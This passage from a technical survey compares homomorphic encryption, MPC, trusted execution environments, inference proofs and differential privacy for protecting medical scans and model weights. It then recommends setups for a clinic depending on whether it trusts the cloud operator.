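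| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The result; weights | A cheating provider; the client | The committed network is the right one | Yes | Separate proofs, small runs | 13 billion | Around a thousand times or more |
| Samples and fingerprints | The choice of model | A cheating provider | The auditor has a trusted copy or record | Partly | No | Commercial models | Almost none |
| Exact replay of training | The training run | A cheating trainer | The auditor is honest | Yes | Yes | 117 million | About twice |
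| Differential privacy | People in the training data | Anyone who sees the model or its answers | The trainer adds the noise | No | Yes, less accurate | 1 billion | Very large batches |

*LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts the slowdown from MPC at 100 to 1,000 times, but it can be much larger for language models. If Bel-0 produces two tokens per second and is 70 times slower than an ordinary model, the ordinary model produces about 140 tokens per second. PUMA, at five minutes per token, would then be 42,000 times slower than the ordinary model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* reports that BumbleBee needs about eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, which would make it 67,000 times slower. Some of that difference comes from hardware.

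The figures for HE have changed faster. *LLM-Redactor*, from April 2026, puts HE at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than plain computation for models with more than 100 million weights. Seven months later, Bel-0 had a smaller slowdown than that, although its single-user preview still costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as plain computation.

For protected hardware, the covariant-obfuscation report cites PipeLLM, which kept throughput loss below 20% on models with 13 to 175 billion weights. According to the same report, Slalom's approach has not spread to large language models because the constant transfers between the TEE and the GPU don't fit the methods that make these models fast, such as keeping a record of earlier tokens in the GPU's memory. TwinShield, another system that *SpliTEE* describes, tries to reduce the problem by running attention and softmax on the GPU as well.

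Only the two TEE designs both keep the input secret and ensure integrity with moderate overhead, and both fail if somebody breaks the TEE. The cryptographic methods for hiding data don't depend on trusted hardware, but most of them don't check the result the server returns. Proofs let the client check the result, but they don't hide the input from the prover.

Defences are weakest for training. Every cryptographic method that hides the training data from the computer processing it has been used only on small networks. A TEE can probably train larger ones, but published tests of protected GPUs mostly measure inference.

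Methods that hide the input do not limit what the agreed output reveals. A hospital that also wants to protect the people in its training data has to add differential privacy and accept the drawbacks of both techniques.

### If the clinic trusts the building

If the clinic is worried about hackers, curious employees and careless resellers, but trusts the cloud company not to tamper with its own servers, it should choose a service that runs the whole model in a TEE. HE would also keep these people out, but it would cost hundreds of times as much and give the clinic no evidence that the answer was right.

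The clinic should buy directly from the company, and its own software should check the attestation before every scan. The software should refuse a server running in a developer's bypass mode, as Phala's server was. It should also accept only machines known to be in the cloud company's data centres. The encryption key for the answer should travel inside the encrypted request, so that nobody can swap it as they could at Venice. Fixed-length replies would hide the label from anyone watching the network.

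This choice also suits the company. If the fingerprint in the attestation covers the weights, the clinic can confirm that the approved network processed its scan, and the company can use the same check to keep its weights from the cloud operator's staff.

The remaining danger is a flaw in the software inside the TEE, like the one at NEAR AI. The clinic can't find such flaws itself, so a cheaper service wouldn't be worth the risk if no outside auditor has examined its code.

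### If the clinic does not trust the building

If the cloud operator might physically open a server, or a government might order it to, this rules out relying on a promise not to retain data. It also rules out both TEE designs, because physical attacks such as TEE.fail are cheap.

Splitting the scan between two operators would work if no single court or owner had power over both, but the clinic may find that hard to establish. Delphi needs no second operator, but it doesn't protect the clinic from a malicious company.

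HE is the better choice here. The server receives only ciphertexts, so it can't read the scan even if it deviates from the protocol, as long as the clinic reveals nothing about the decrypted results. The server's location therefore doesn't matter to the clinic. It does matter to the company, because its weights are readable on that server, so the company might run the encrypted computation inside a TEE to protect them. Someone who broke the TEE would get the weights but not the scan.

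A full-sized chest image is too large for the encrypted classifiers built so far. The company could avoid this problem with the method that HETAL and BlindTuner use for training, in which the client runs a public network itself and encrypts only the resulting features. The server would then compute only the last few layers. This works only if the features are good enough to detect tumours.

The clinic also needs some protection against false answers. It can mix in old scans whose diagnosis it already knows, because a server that can't read the scans can't tell which are tests. A few dozen test scans with known tumours would probably expose a server that often returned a false "clear". The clinic should then change providers without saying which answer was wrong, since a malicious server could use such complaints to learn about the secret key.

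These tests would not catch a server that falsified one particular patient's result, and stored ciphertexts would become readable if somebody broke the lattice problem. For a scan that must stay secret for fifty years, the clinic would do better to pay the company for a copy of the network and run it in the building. It would also do better to summarise records with an open language model on its own machine, because that model can read the whole record, while Bel-0 accepts only 128 tokens.
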